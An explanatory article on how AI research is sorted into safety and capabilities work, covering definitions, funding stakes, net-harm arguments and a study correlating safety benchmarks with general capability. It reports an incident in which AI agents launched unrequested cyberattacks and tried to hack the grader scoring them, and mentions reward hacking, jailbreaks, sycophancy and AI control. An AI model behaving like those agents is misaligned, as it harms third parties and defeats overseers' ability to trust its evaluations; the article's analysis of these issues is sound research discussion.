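# How the Line Between AI Safety Research and AI Capabilities Research Is Drawn and Disputed

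## What safety research and capabilities research mean, and what depends on the label

People who fund, conduct or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) research commonly divide it into two kinds. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or do it more cheaply. AI companies and grant-makers routinely use both labels, which entered legislative proposals in 2026. There is no generally accepted test for which label a project deserves, and some projects seem to fit both.

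Chatbot training is the standard example. A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. Developers therefore ask people to rate the model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The resulting model follows instructions better and comes closer to doing what its users want, which looks like progress on safety. It is also more useful, and its developer can charge for it, so it is unclear whether the work that produced it should be called safety research or capabilities research.

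RLHF counts as both safety research and capabilities research under ordinary definitions. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* (∩ means overlap), an undated guide for researchers, defines capabilities work as "enhancing and expanding the abilities of AI systems", including better performance on existing tasks. It defines alignment work as making systems safe, reliable and consistent with human values. The guide gives RLHF as the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capabilities, and advises researchers to look for more projects like it, partly because they can help a company launch products. That answer may be enough for a researcher choosing a topic. It is less help to a funder who wants to pay for safety without paying for capabilities, or to a lawmaker who wants to restrict one and leave the other alone.

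### The basic terms

Alignment is one part of safety. It concerns whether a system pursues the aims its developers or users intend. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping a terrorist make a pathogen is safety work but hardly alignment work in this sense, since a chatbot that helped would be doing what its user wanted.

An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how a failure of alignment differs from a lack of capability. A swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged the economic damage minimal but worried that a later, more capable swarm with a similar level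 of misalignment could do catastrophic damage. This comparison makes sense only if capability can increase while alignment stays the same.

Capability has its own measures, such as pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this figure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good results. He writes that models learn in this second stage to solve science problems and write code, and also to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Capability and safety are easy enough to tell apart in a finished system, but much harder to separate in the work that produced it, because the same stage of training supplies both.

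The terms "alignment" and "capability" first described properties of AI systems, and Richard Ngo, who previously worked at OpenAI, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that they are still most useful that way. Machine-learning researchers used to judge a model by the tasks they had trained it on. Large language models then improved at many tasks more or less in parallel, and it became natural to speak of a model's general capability. People later applied both terms to research, calling work "alignment research" if it could make systems more aligned and "capabilities research" if it could make them more capable. Ngo calls this extension "a fraught endeavor". Researchers can test a system today, but the effects of a piece of research appear later and often depend on how other people use it.

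Even when applied to systems, the word "aligned" has changed in meaning. Commenters under Ngo's post traced the habit of calling existing models "aligned" to OpenAI's papers and announcements of 2021 and January 2022. They recalled that many people in the field complained at the time that a word for a hard future problem was being used to describe a well-behaved product. The vocabulary remains unsettled, and Ngo (2026), in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, lists "alignment research" among concepts too vague or confused to support clear thinking about advanced AI.

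Two more terms describe how safety and capabilities research affect each other. A capability externality is a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety work. For example, a team studying how a neural network stores facts, in the hope of detecting when a model is lying, might discover that a large part of the network does almost nothing. Another team could use that finding to build a cheaper model. The opposite is an "alignment tax", the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. The same safety method can have both effects, in different respects.

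Whether an externality matters depends on an older argument about the order in which technologies arrive, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies, such as a destructive nanobot that copies itself in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means having defences in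 place before many independent powers can attack. Developments that help offence and defence equally are, with some exceptions, neutral for security.

Applied to AI, the argument is much of the reason the safety label matters. A project that advances both oversight of AI systems and the systems themselves by a year does not change which comes first. If it advances oversight by a year and the systems by only a month, it is worth doing despite the capability gain. So a capability gain disqualifies a project only if it is too large relative to the safety gain, and both are difficult to estimate.

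Which technologies are worth promoting also depends on which danger one has in mind. Bostrom's list of technologies especially worth promoting included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, including nanotechnology. Someone who regards advanced AI itself as the main hazard can accept the same principle and still count research toward superintelligence as dangerous rather than worth promoting.

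### How the labels came into use

The early literature on AI risk was theoretical. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and kill everyone. Such work presumably raised few questions about whether it counted as safety or capabilities research, because philosophical analysis of hypothetical systems did not make any existing system more capable.

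That changed with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of 2016 by Amodei and several co-authors, which turned the philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. It had five parts:

- negative side effects, or damage that a system causes on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people cannot check piece by piece;
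- safe exploration, or trying out new actions without disasters;
- robustness to distributional shift, which means behaving properly in conditions unlike those of training.

Machine-learning researchers could run experiments on all of these problems, so the agenda brought safety research into the laboratory. It also made safety research overlap with ordinary research, because an engineer with no interest in existential risk would want to fix most of the same problems. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* counts distribution shift among the "fundamental machine learning problems" on which some alignment work centres.

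The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models then took up safety work. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic on the theory that a company could build AI carefully, publish its safety techniques for others to adopt, and lead competitors to match its practices. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) concedes that although a leading company has more influence over the rest of the industry, "being ahead also accelerates the field". A company with this strategy does capabilities research partly to improve safety, so labeling each project as either safety or capabilities does not describe its work very well.

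By 2026 the labels appeared in job titles. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calling on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included a vice president for "AI Safety & Alignment" at Google and a "Director of Alignment and Risk" at Meta. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so support for pacing extended beyond safety staff. In September Amodei called for companies to slow capabilities growth so that risk prevention could keep up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

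Amodei's case for slowing down, much like Bostrom's, depends on the order in which things happen. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Studying them for that purpose was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are a "gold mine of insight". If that is right, some safety research could not have happened until capabilities research had produced something to study. Critics of the companies may reply that this reasoning can justify almost any advance after the fact, and it doesn't specify when to stop. Amodei's answer in 2026 was that the time to slow down had come.

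### What depends on the label

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term *boundary-work* for efforts to draw a line around a kind of research in order to win authority, money or autonomy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use the idea to discuss a neighbouring dispute between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. The two sides argue over who is doing "real" safety, which venues confer status and which problems deserve funding. The line between safety and capabilities research affects many of the same things, so it is reasonable to ask who is drawing it and what they gain from where it falls. The answer does not settle whether the line is in the right place, because a researcher who needs a grant can still have an excellent argument that the project is safety work.

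The label affects grants most directly, since some funders set money aside for alignment research and must decide what qualifies. It affects careers almost as directly. In the discussion under his 2024 post, Ngo says that people select for "alignment researchers" when they offer workshop invitations, funding, career coaching and mentorship. A narrow definition excludes some people from each of these. Companies also use their reputation for safety to compete for recruits. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rival companies took more interest in a practice after a few candidates cited it when turning them down. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Because a reputation for safety is worth money, companies have a reason to earn it, but also to apply the term "safety" too broadly.

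Computing power, or compute, is the scarce resource inside the companies. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it spent on AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's accounting of compute as one of several ways for the public to follow that pace. A share this small is sensitive to how safety work is defined. If projects using another 3% of the total were relabeled as safety work, the share would rise by half, to about 9%, without any change in the research itself.

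A document written for safety purposes can contain information that helps competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is both a respectable safety reason and a commercial reason for secrecy, and outsiders who cannot see the redacted passages have little way to tell how much each reason mattered.

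Legal treatment may become the most important thing that depends on the label. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies shift compute away from capabilities research and towards customers and safety research. Any such scheme needs a definition of each category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would still slow AI progress if companies reframed their activities to escape it. They accept that it will misclassify some harmless work as capabilities, and consider it a much worse error to classify capabilities work as harmless. A funder trying to find every promising safety project might well prefer to err the other way, so regulators and funders may need different definitions.

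Much of machine learning fits neither label. Ngo calls work *applications research* if it improves performance in a fairly narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far beyond it. For example, a model that spots faults in circuit boards does little to advance general-purpose AI and nothing to make it safer. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines capabilities research more broadly, as any improvement on an existing task, so the same model would count as capabilities work.

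How small the safety field appears depends heavily on what counts as capabilities research. Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. They kept 6,442, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched both safety and ethics keywords. If all 95,887 discarded papers were capabilities research, they would outnumber the safety-only papers by about 33 to one. Ngo considers some comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading, because so much of the supposed capabilities work is on applications. A fairer ratio would require sorting the discarded papers to find which are capabilities research.

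## Sorting research by intent, by effect or by method

The main ways to sort research into safety and capabilities are by what the researchers are trying to achieve (intent), what their results do to AI systems and the world (effect), or how they do the work (method). In easy cases, the choice of criterion makes no difference. A larger training run for a commercial chatbot, for example, is capabilities work by all three. The choice does affect how projects like RLHF are classified, and these are also the projects that funders and regulators find hardest to judge.

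### Intent

The simplest test is purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. The two philosophers ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, regardless of what people mean by the phrase now. They want the concept to explain what unites the work that everyone already calls AI safety, and to help reduce harm, since a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts governments consult.

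Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this broad definition against two narrower ones. The first restricts AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems. They object that much of the field's central work consists of experiments on present systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both. Under the catastrophe definition, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that framed its results in terms of future systems would be doing safety research. The second narrow definition treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies and manages hazards in systems such as aircraft. This would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power and proposals to license large models.

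The broad definition includes research on bias, misinformation and privacy. It excludes, for example, research on whether an algorithm's power over people is legitimate, which is a different question from whether it harms them. Under this definition, a project can also belong to several fields at once.

This intent-based definition separates safety from capabilities research poorly, though that was not its main purpose. It counts any project that aims to reduce harm as safety research, no matter how much more powerful the project also makes models. If a company trained the most powerful model yet built and sincerely intended to study it for signs of misalignment, the training run would qualify.

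In the discussion under Ngo's 2024 post, one commenter defended sorting by intent. The commenter proposed calling work alignment research when its goals are primarily to make AIs aligned, and capabilities research when they are primarily to make AIs more capable. The commenter argued that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects because people usually state them. Ngo replied that, under this definition, someone could read all the papers by Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), on that subject and still not know whether they were alignment research. The papers do not show how much Olah was motivated by curiosity and how much by concern about AI. Ngo also feared that grants would go to whoever professed the right beliefs.

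The commenter agreed that grant-makers should judge a proposal by whether it looks useful for alignment. On this view, individuals can use intent to choose what to work on, but funders have to estimate effects. Similarly, in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's ideal research community, a project's aim determines whether it belongs to the field, but its priority depends on how much it can be expected to reduce harm.

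### Effect

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers the best-developed test for sorting research by effect. The paper is a guide to judging how research affects existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. It begins with the point that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model avoids some mistakes, but it can also act more destructively or be more useful to a malicious person. A knowledgeable, quick-witted agent is not necessarily honest or kind. So a safety paper should get little credit for an improvement that comes merely from making the model smarter.

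One illustration compares three models. Model B scores higher than the starting model, A, on some measure of safety and the same on general capability, while model C scores higher than A on both. B is clearly safer than A, but it is uncertain whether C is safer overall, because its extra capability has mixed effects.

Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure both how much a method improves its safety metric and how much it changes a standard indicator of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a large image-recognition test) or the score in Atari games. They apply this to anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at anomaly detection anyway, but some methods pass because they improve detection without substantially raising accuracy.

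The same approach can break up a goal that is too broad. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (matching confidence to how often one is right) and honesty. Raising accuracy advances general capability, so they advise teams that want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty. They are wary of training models on user preferences for a similar reason, since "users prefer smarter models".

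Some ordinary capabilities work also improves safety. Pretraining a model on a large general dataset makes it more robust, and an agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause damage by accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not count such work as safety research, because they want safety research to improve safety by more than would have happened by default.

They also consider the objection that some safety problems can be studied only in more capable models. They answer that many neglected problems do not require such models, and that safety researchers can rely on others to advance capabilities and then use the results. If Amodei is right that researchers could learn little about alignment even from the models of 2023, the first claim was too optimistic. But that would not mean safety researchers had to build better models themselves.

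Ngo, in *Defining alignment research*, doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects, because great research tends to link fields in ways that become apparent only along the way. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws that also applied to objects on earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to explain the evolution of all life. Breakthroughs in understanding neural networks should likewise be useful for many purposes. Scalable oversight may already be an example, since it can both catch misbehaviour and clean up training data. Ngo cites a finding that AI critics identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". The measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for would capture what a method does to a model when the paper comes out, but not what other people later build with it.

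Experts also disagree about which effects are good, so better forecasts would not end the argument. Ngo attributes this disagreement to different beliefs about where the danger lies. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more existing research looks useless or harmful to them, as it does to Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano, by contrast, has defended the development of RLHF.

The undated post *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* adds that whether research is good or bad on balance "isn't an inherent property" of it. It compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery speeds up those that depend on it. On this view, a finding could be harmless while another ingredient of dangerous AI is decades away but become harmful once that ingredient exists.

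### Method

Ngo gives up on sorting research by impact and proposes looking at the kind of work instead. He identifies two features he considers valuable for preventing misalignment.

The first is attention to the worst case. Most machine-learning research tries to improve a model's average performance. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that it won't be detected. Ngo compares this to cybersecurity. Ideally every software engineer would build secure systems, but security takes different skills and seldom happens unless a team makes it the main priority.

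The second is an effort to understand how models think. Engineering aims to make things work, and science aims to understand how they work. Ngo further divides the science, using terms from the history of psychology. Behaviourist science studies how training affects what a model does. Cognitivist science studies the internal processes that lead the model to do it. Combining the two features gives a grid of nine cells, each with a typical example:

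| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models with more data and compute. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. AI control is the search for safeguards that would hold even if a model tried to get around them. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. The "pessimistic case" falls between the average case and the worst case.

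Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left corner of a table and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. By this definition, RLHF is fairly capabilities-like, though less so than scaling. Ngo admits that the placements are subjective. For instance, Ngo puts adversarial robustness in the engineering row because the best defences are still "fairly hacky", even though the field has attracted plenty of rigorous science.

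A later review of the post agreed with its general direction but proposed different axes. The reviewer would replace "cognitivist" with "gears-level", for research that explains an underlying mechanism. Researchers can examine a model's internals and still report only that adjusting some setting improves performance. The reviewer would also replace "worst-case" with "robust", for methods that work when even one failure is unacceptable, rather than methods that are patched after each failure. The reviewer wanted research to study people as well as machines, since people are confused about their own preferences and an AI has to be aligned with somebody. Finally, the reviewer added precision, although a precise result can still be superficial, as with the laws that predict how models improve with scale.

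Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws a similar line between mainstream AI research, which shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, and alignment research, which has to show what a system cannot be made to do and bound the worst outcomes. A 99.9% success rate is excellent in mainstream research, but in alignment research the 0.1% of failures is the interesting part.

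Navaie also checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small, one person coded it, and the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 17% to 69%. But if the larger study under way finds something similar, a strict method test would exclude much of what researchers now publish as alignment work.

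The method test is easier to apply than the effect test, because a reviewer can see from a paper what was done, but it doesn't guarantee anything about consequences. Agent foundations sits in the corner of the grid furthest from capabilities, yet Ngo notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early centre of this work, kept its research secret partly because it thought the results might advance AI capabilities. A project's place on the grid also doesn't show whether it will succeed. One commenter warned that moving researchers from scalable oversight to agent foundations might even do harm, and Ngo agreed that the ranking should take account of feasibility. Judging feasibility requires forecasting effects, which the method test was designed to avoid.

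### How much capability a safety gain can justify

Suppose someone has managed to estimate the effects of two projects that need the same amount of labour. Project A would yield 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, while Project B would yield 1 unit of safety and no capability. Which should a funder prefer?

A rule that ranks projects by the ratio of safety gained to capability gained favours B. A's ratio is 10, and B's is unlimited because it has no capability cost at all. A net rule instead subtracts the harm from the benefit:

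net value = safety gain − X × capability gain

X is the number of units of safety needed to make up for one unit of capability. Project A is worth 10 − X and project B is worth 1, so A is better whenever X is below 9. If X is between 9 and 10, A still does more good than harm, but B is the better use of the labour. If X is above 10, A does more harm than good.

The ratio rule makes sense if the world can tolerate only a fixed amount of further capability and has researchers to spare, because choosing the projects with the highest ratios then yields the most safety for that amount of capability. If researchers are scarce, the rule wastes their effort, since it would favour B even if B yielded only a hundredth of a unit of safety.

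The comparison between A and B also depends on which ratio is meant. Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving the balance between safety and general capabilities, which could refer to the totals instead of the gains from a single project. If both totals stood at 100, A would be better, because it would raise the ratio to 110/101, or about 1.09, while B would raise it only to 101/100, or 1.01. Under their more cautious advice, which is to avoid capability externalities altogether, B is the better choice.

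Many apparent disputes about a project are really about X. Someone who thinks AI is close to becoming uncontrollable will set X high, while someone who expects decades of warning will set it low. The two can agree on every fact about project A and still disagree about whether to fund it.

Whether a project's ratio of safety to capability progress is favorable also depends on how much of each kind of work remains, a point raised in connection with the post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*. Suppose that making advanced AI safe needs another 100 units of safety research, and building it needs another 50 units of capability research. Project A contributes 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, completing 10% of the first task and 2% of the second, which is favorable. If building advanced AI needs only 5 more units, the same project completes 20% of the capability work and still only 10% of the safety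 work, so it brings the danger closer faster than the remedy. The post also suggests that researchers who have many ideas and are willing to drop them are likely to end up with better ratios than those devoted to one big idea, because they can choose among their ideas with the ratio in mind.

X may not even be positive. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, which lowers the hazard. But the world then spends longer at each level, so there is more time for someone to misuse the models or for the models to act against their developers' intentions. Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI.

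*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 discussion, argues more directly for a negative X, at least for some work. It holds that ordinary capabilities work can make models better at alignment research, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is much more helpful for experimental alignment work than the older Opus 4.1. The argument depends on the assumption that models will stay about as well aligned as they are now. Anyone who expects more capable models to become less trustworthy would reject that assumption and hesitate to rely on their alignment research.

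### Whether safety research can do net harm

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on existential risk for many years, argues that whether a unit of safety is good, as the arithmetic so far assumes, depends on what people do with it. An AI that obeys its user's intentions can help that user build a dangerous AI. A truthful AI can help by answering the user's questions, and tools for seeing inside a model help developers improve it faster. In his view, no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its safety depends on the human environment in which it is used.

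Critch also argues that advances in alignment almost always shorten the time until very powerful AI arrives, because AI companies almost immediately put any better way of making a system do what people want into their products and their own developers' tools. Critch does not mean this as a case against alignment research, and thinks that earlier arrival can sometimes make humanity safer, for instance by preventing a build-up of computing power that a later AI could suddenly exploit. Critch concludes that whether research counts as safety or capabilities is a separate question from whether it is good or bad for humanity, and that researchers have to think about who will use their results and how. Critch offers no simple rule for doing this, so the argument is more convincing as a criticism of the labels than as help for funders choosing between applications.

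Other work supports the point about misuse. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that methods for preventing harmful output also serve censorship and manipulation, and matches current techniques to possible and actual misuses. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts that some alignment work may raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but denies that this is enough reason to give up on alignment. It proposes that technical alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious people, and suggests looking for methods that reduce the trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse, possibly including AI control.

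The usual reply to the point about timelines is that safety researchers speed up AI very little, because they are few and are not trying to. One participant in these debates guessed that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and completely ignored their work's effects on capabilities, they would accelerate overall progress by less than 1%. Another estimated that if safety researchers stopped publishing and this halved their pace, it would slow capabilities research far less. Both are rough estimates, and they assume that safety researchers' ideas are about as useful for capabilities as anyone else's. Critics answer that a few ideas from safety researchers, human feedback above all, have had far more influence than the number of people involved would suggest.

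Safety research could also do harm by making a dangerous system safe enough to release. Suppose a company will release a system if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 5%, and it holds back its latest system because the risk is 20%. Safety research then cuts the risk to 4%, and the company releases the system. The public now faces a 4% risk where it had faced none, which the company accepts because it would bear only part of the harm. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research would have cut the public's risk from 20% to 4%. Whether the research helps or harms therefore depends on what companies would do without it.

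*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a 2026 post whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, makes a related argument about competition. Without regulation, reckless companies can skip the safeguards that researchers recommend, while cautious companies adopt them and slow down. The reckless companies' small lead then grows, because greater capability attracts investment and helps a company build its next model. The post concedes that its weakest premise is that caution slows a company down. The leading companies currently have similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety, and a reputation for safety can help a company recruit. The post recommends spending more on policy and advocacy, ideally without cutting research. The argument would no longer apply if every company had to adopt the safeguards.

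*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) makes a narrower objection, to taking such jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Remmelt argues that safety researchers there cannot keep up with the growing complexity of the models, and that their techniques help turn those models into products. Remmelt also argues that managers under competitive pressure can move these researchers to other work, and that their presence makes the company look responsible to recruits, politicians and customers.

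Derek Shiller replied that even a researcher with little influence learns what is happening inside the company, can make colleagues take the risks more seriously, and can expose reckless behaviour. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists such jobs, also disagreed, saying that even a non-safety role at one of these companies could be the best step for some people. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux, and would have some hope that employees' presence was a net good if some of them really did speak out about malpractice. Outsiders can observe such whistleblowing, unlike most of the quantities in this debate.

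The most general argument against safety work comes from Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, who present it as a philosophical puzzle. A rock climber is certain to fall. At four feet up she asks for chalk, which would help her to climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk is wrong, because she would fall from a greater height. The argument about AI has the same form:

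1. A serious safety failure will occur at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, by postponing it.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that they should not provide the safety measures. This reasoning does not apply to most other technologies. For example, sterilising a surgical instrument does not make it more dangerous over time.

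Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, unlike destruction. Mitigators deny the second premise because measures that limit the damage could make even a late failure bearable. Cappelen and colleagues answer that harm is usually harder to undo than to cause, and that some harm, such as death, is permanent.

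The third family, the holists, object to judging everything by the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues offer a good example in support of this objection. A terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first successful attack will then be a bigger one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the AI case is less clear, because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, but they grant that the question needs careful treatment.

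The third premise seems the most open to attack. It requires AI to keep gaining power as long as nothing goes badly wrong. If companies or governments limit how powerful AI systems become, postponing the first failure need not make it worse. Even without such limits, Cappelen and colleagues allow that some safety measures are worth having. These measures would be like handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber get higher but which she could also grab if she fell.

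## Testing safety benchmarks against general capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure how much a safety method also raises general capability. They later joined a larger group that applied the same idea to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), examines whether a model can score well on a test of truthfulness, fairness or robustness just by being more capable. If it can, a company could train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. The study is still the main attempt to draw the line between safety and capabilities research by measurement. Its models are now old, but later researchers have reused the method and sometimes the data.

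### How the test works

Ren and colleagues first collected scores on twelve capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They analysed 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, separately from 26 chat models, which were trained further to follow instructions. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

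They then standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, a benchmark with scores from 10 to 90 would count for more than one with scores from 60 to 70.

The next step turns each row into a single number. An average of the twelve scores would do this, but the team used the *first principal component*, which is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights could increase the variation without limit.) It gives more weight to benchmarks that rise and fall with the rest:

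capability score = w₁ × score on benchmark 1 + … + w₁₂ × score on benchmark 12

For example, the chat model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variance in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so the benchmarks ranked the models in largely the same order.

Finally, the team arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer, and calculated its *rank correlation* with the capability score. A rank correlation (here Spearman's, written ρ) ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. With n models and no ties,

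ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose two safety benchmarks are each run on five models with capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If the first gives safety ranks of 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, only the last two models change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the second gives 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the differences are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1, so Σd² is 14 and ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.4 as low, so only the second benchmark would pass. But five models are too few to conclude much from a figure of 0.3, since about a third of all possible orders give a correlation at least that high. Only 4% give 0.9 or more.

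For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. The researchers also compared each safety score with the model's training compute, where they could estimate it, and mostly found a similar pattern.

### What the correlations were

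Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely related to general capability. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Calibration and accuracy together | 0.96 |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in scalable oversight experiments | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
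| ANLI | Language questions that fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| RMS calibration error | Calibration alone | 0.20 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
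| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For the two calibration measures, the comparison is with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of the capability score.

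Benchmarks on the same subject could give very different results. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations in ETHICS but did worse on MACHIAVELLI and tests of sycophancy, which record how a model behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

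Tests of adversarial robustness also differed in how closely they tracked general capability. More capable models did well on ANLI, whose questions had fooled the best models of their time, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks. Among image models, the correlation with ordinary accuracy was 0.98 for a set of naturally confusing photographs and −0.42 for images that an attacker had altered slightly to cause mistakes. Researchers had long argued in general terms about whether robustness is just another capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that such arguments are a poor guide because they apply equally well to tests with opposite results.

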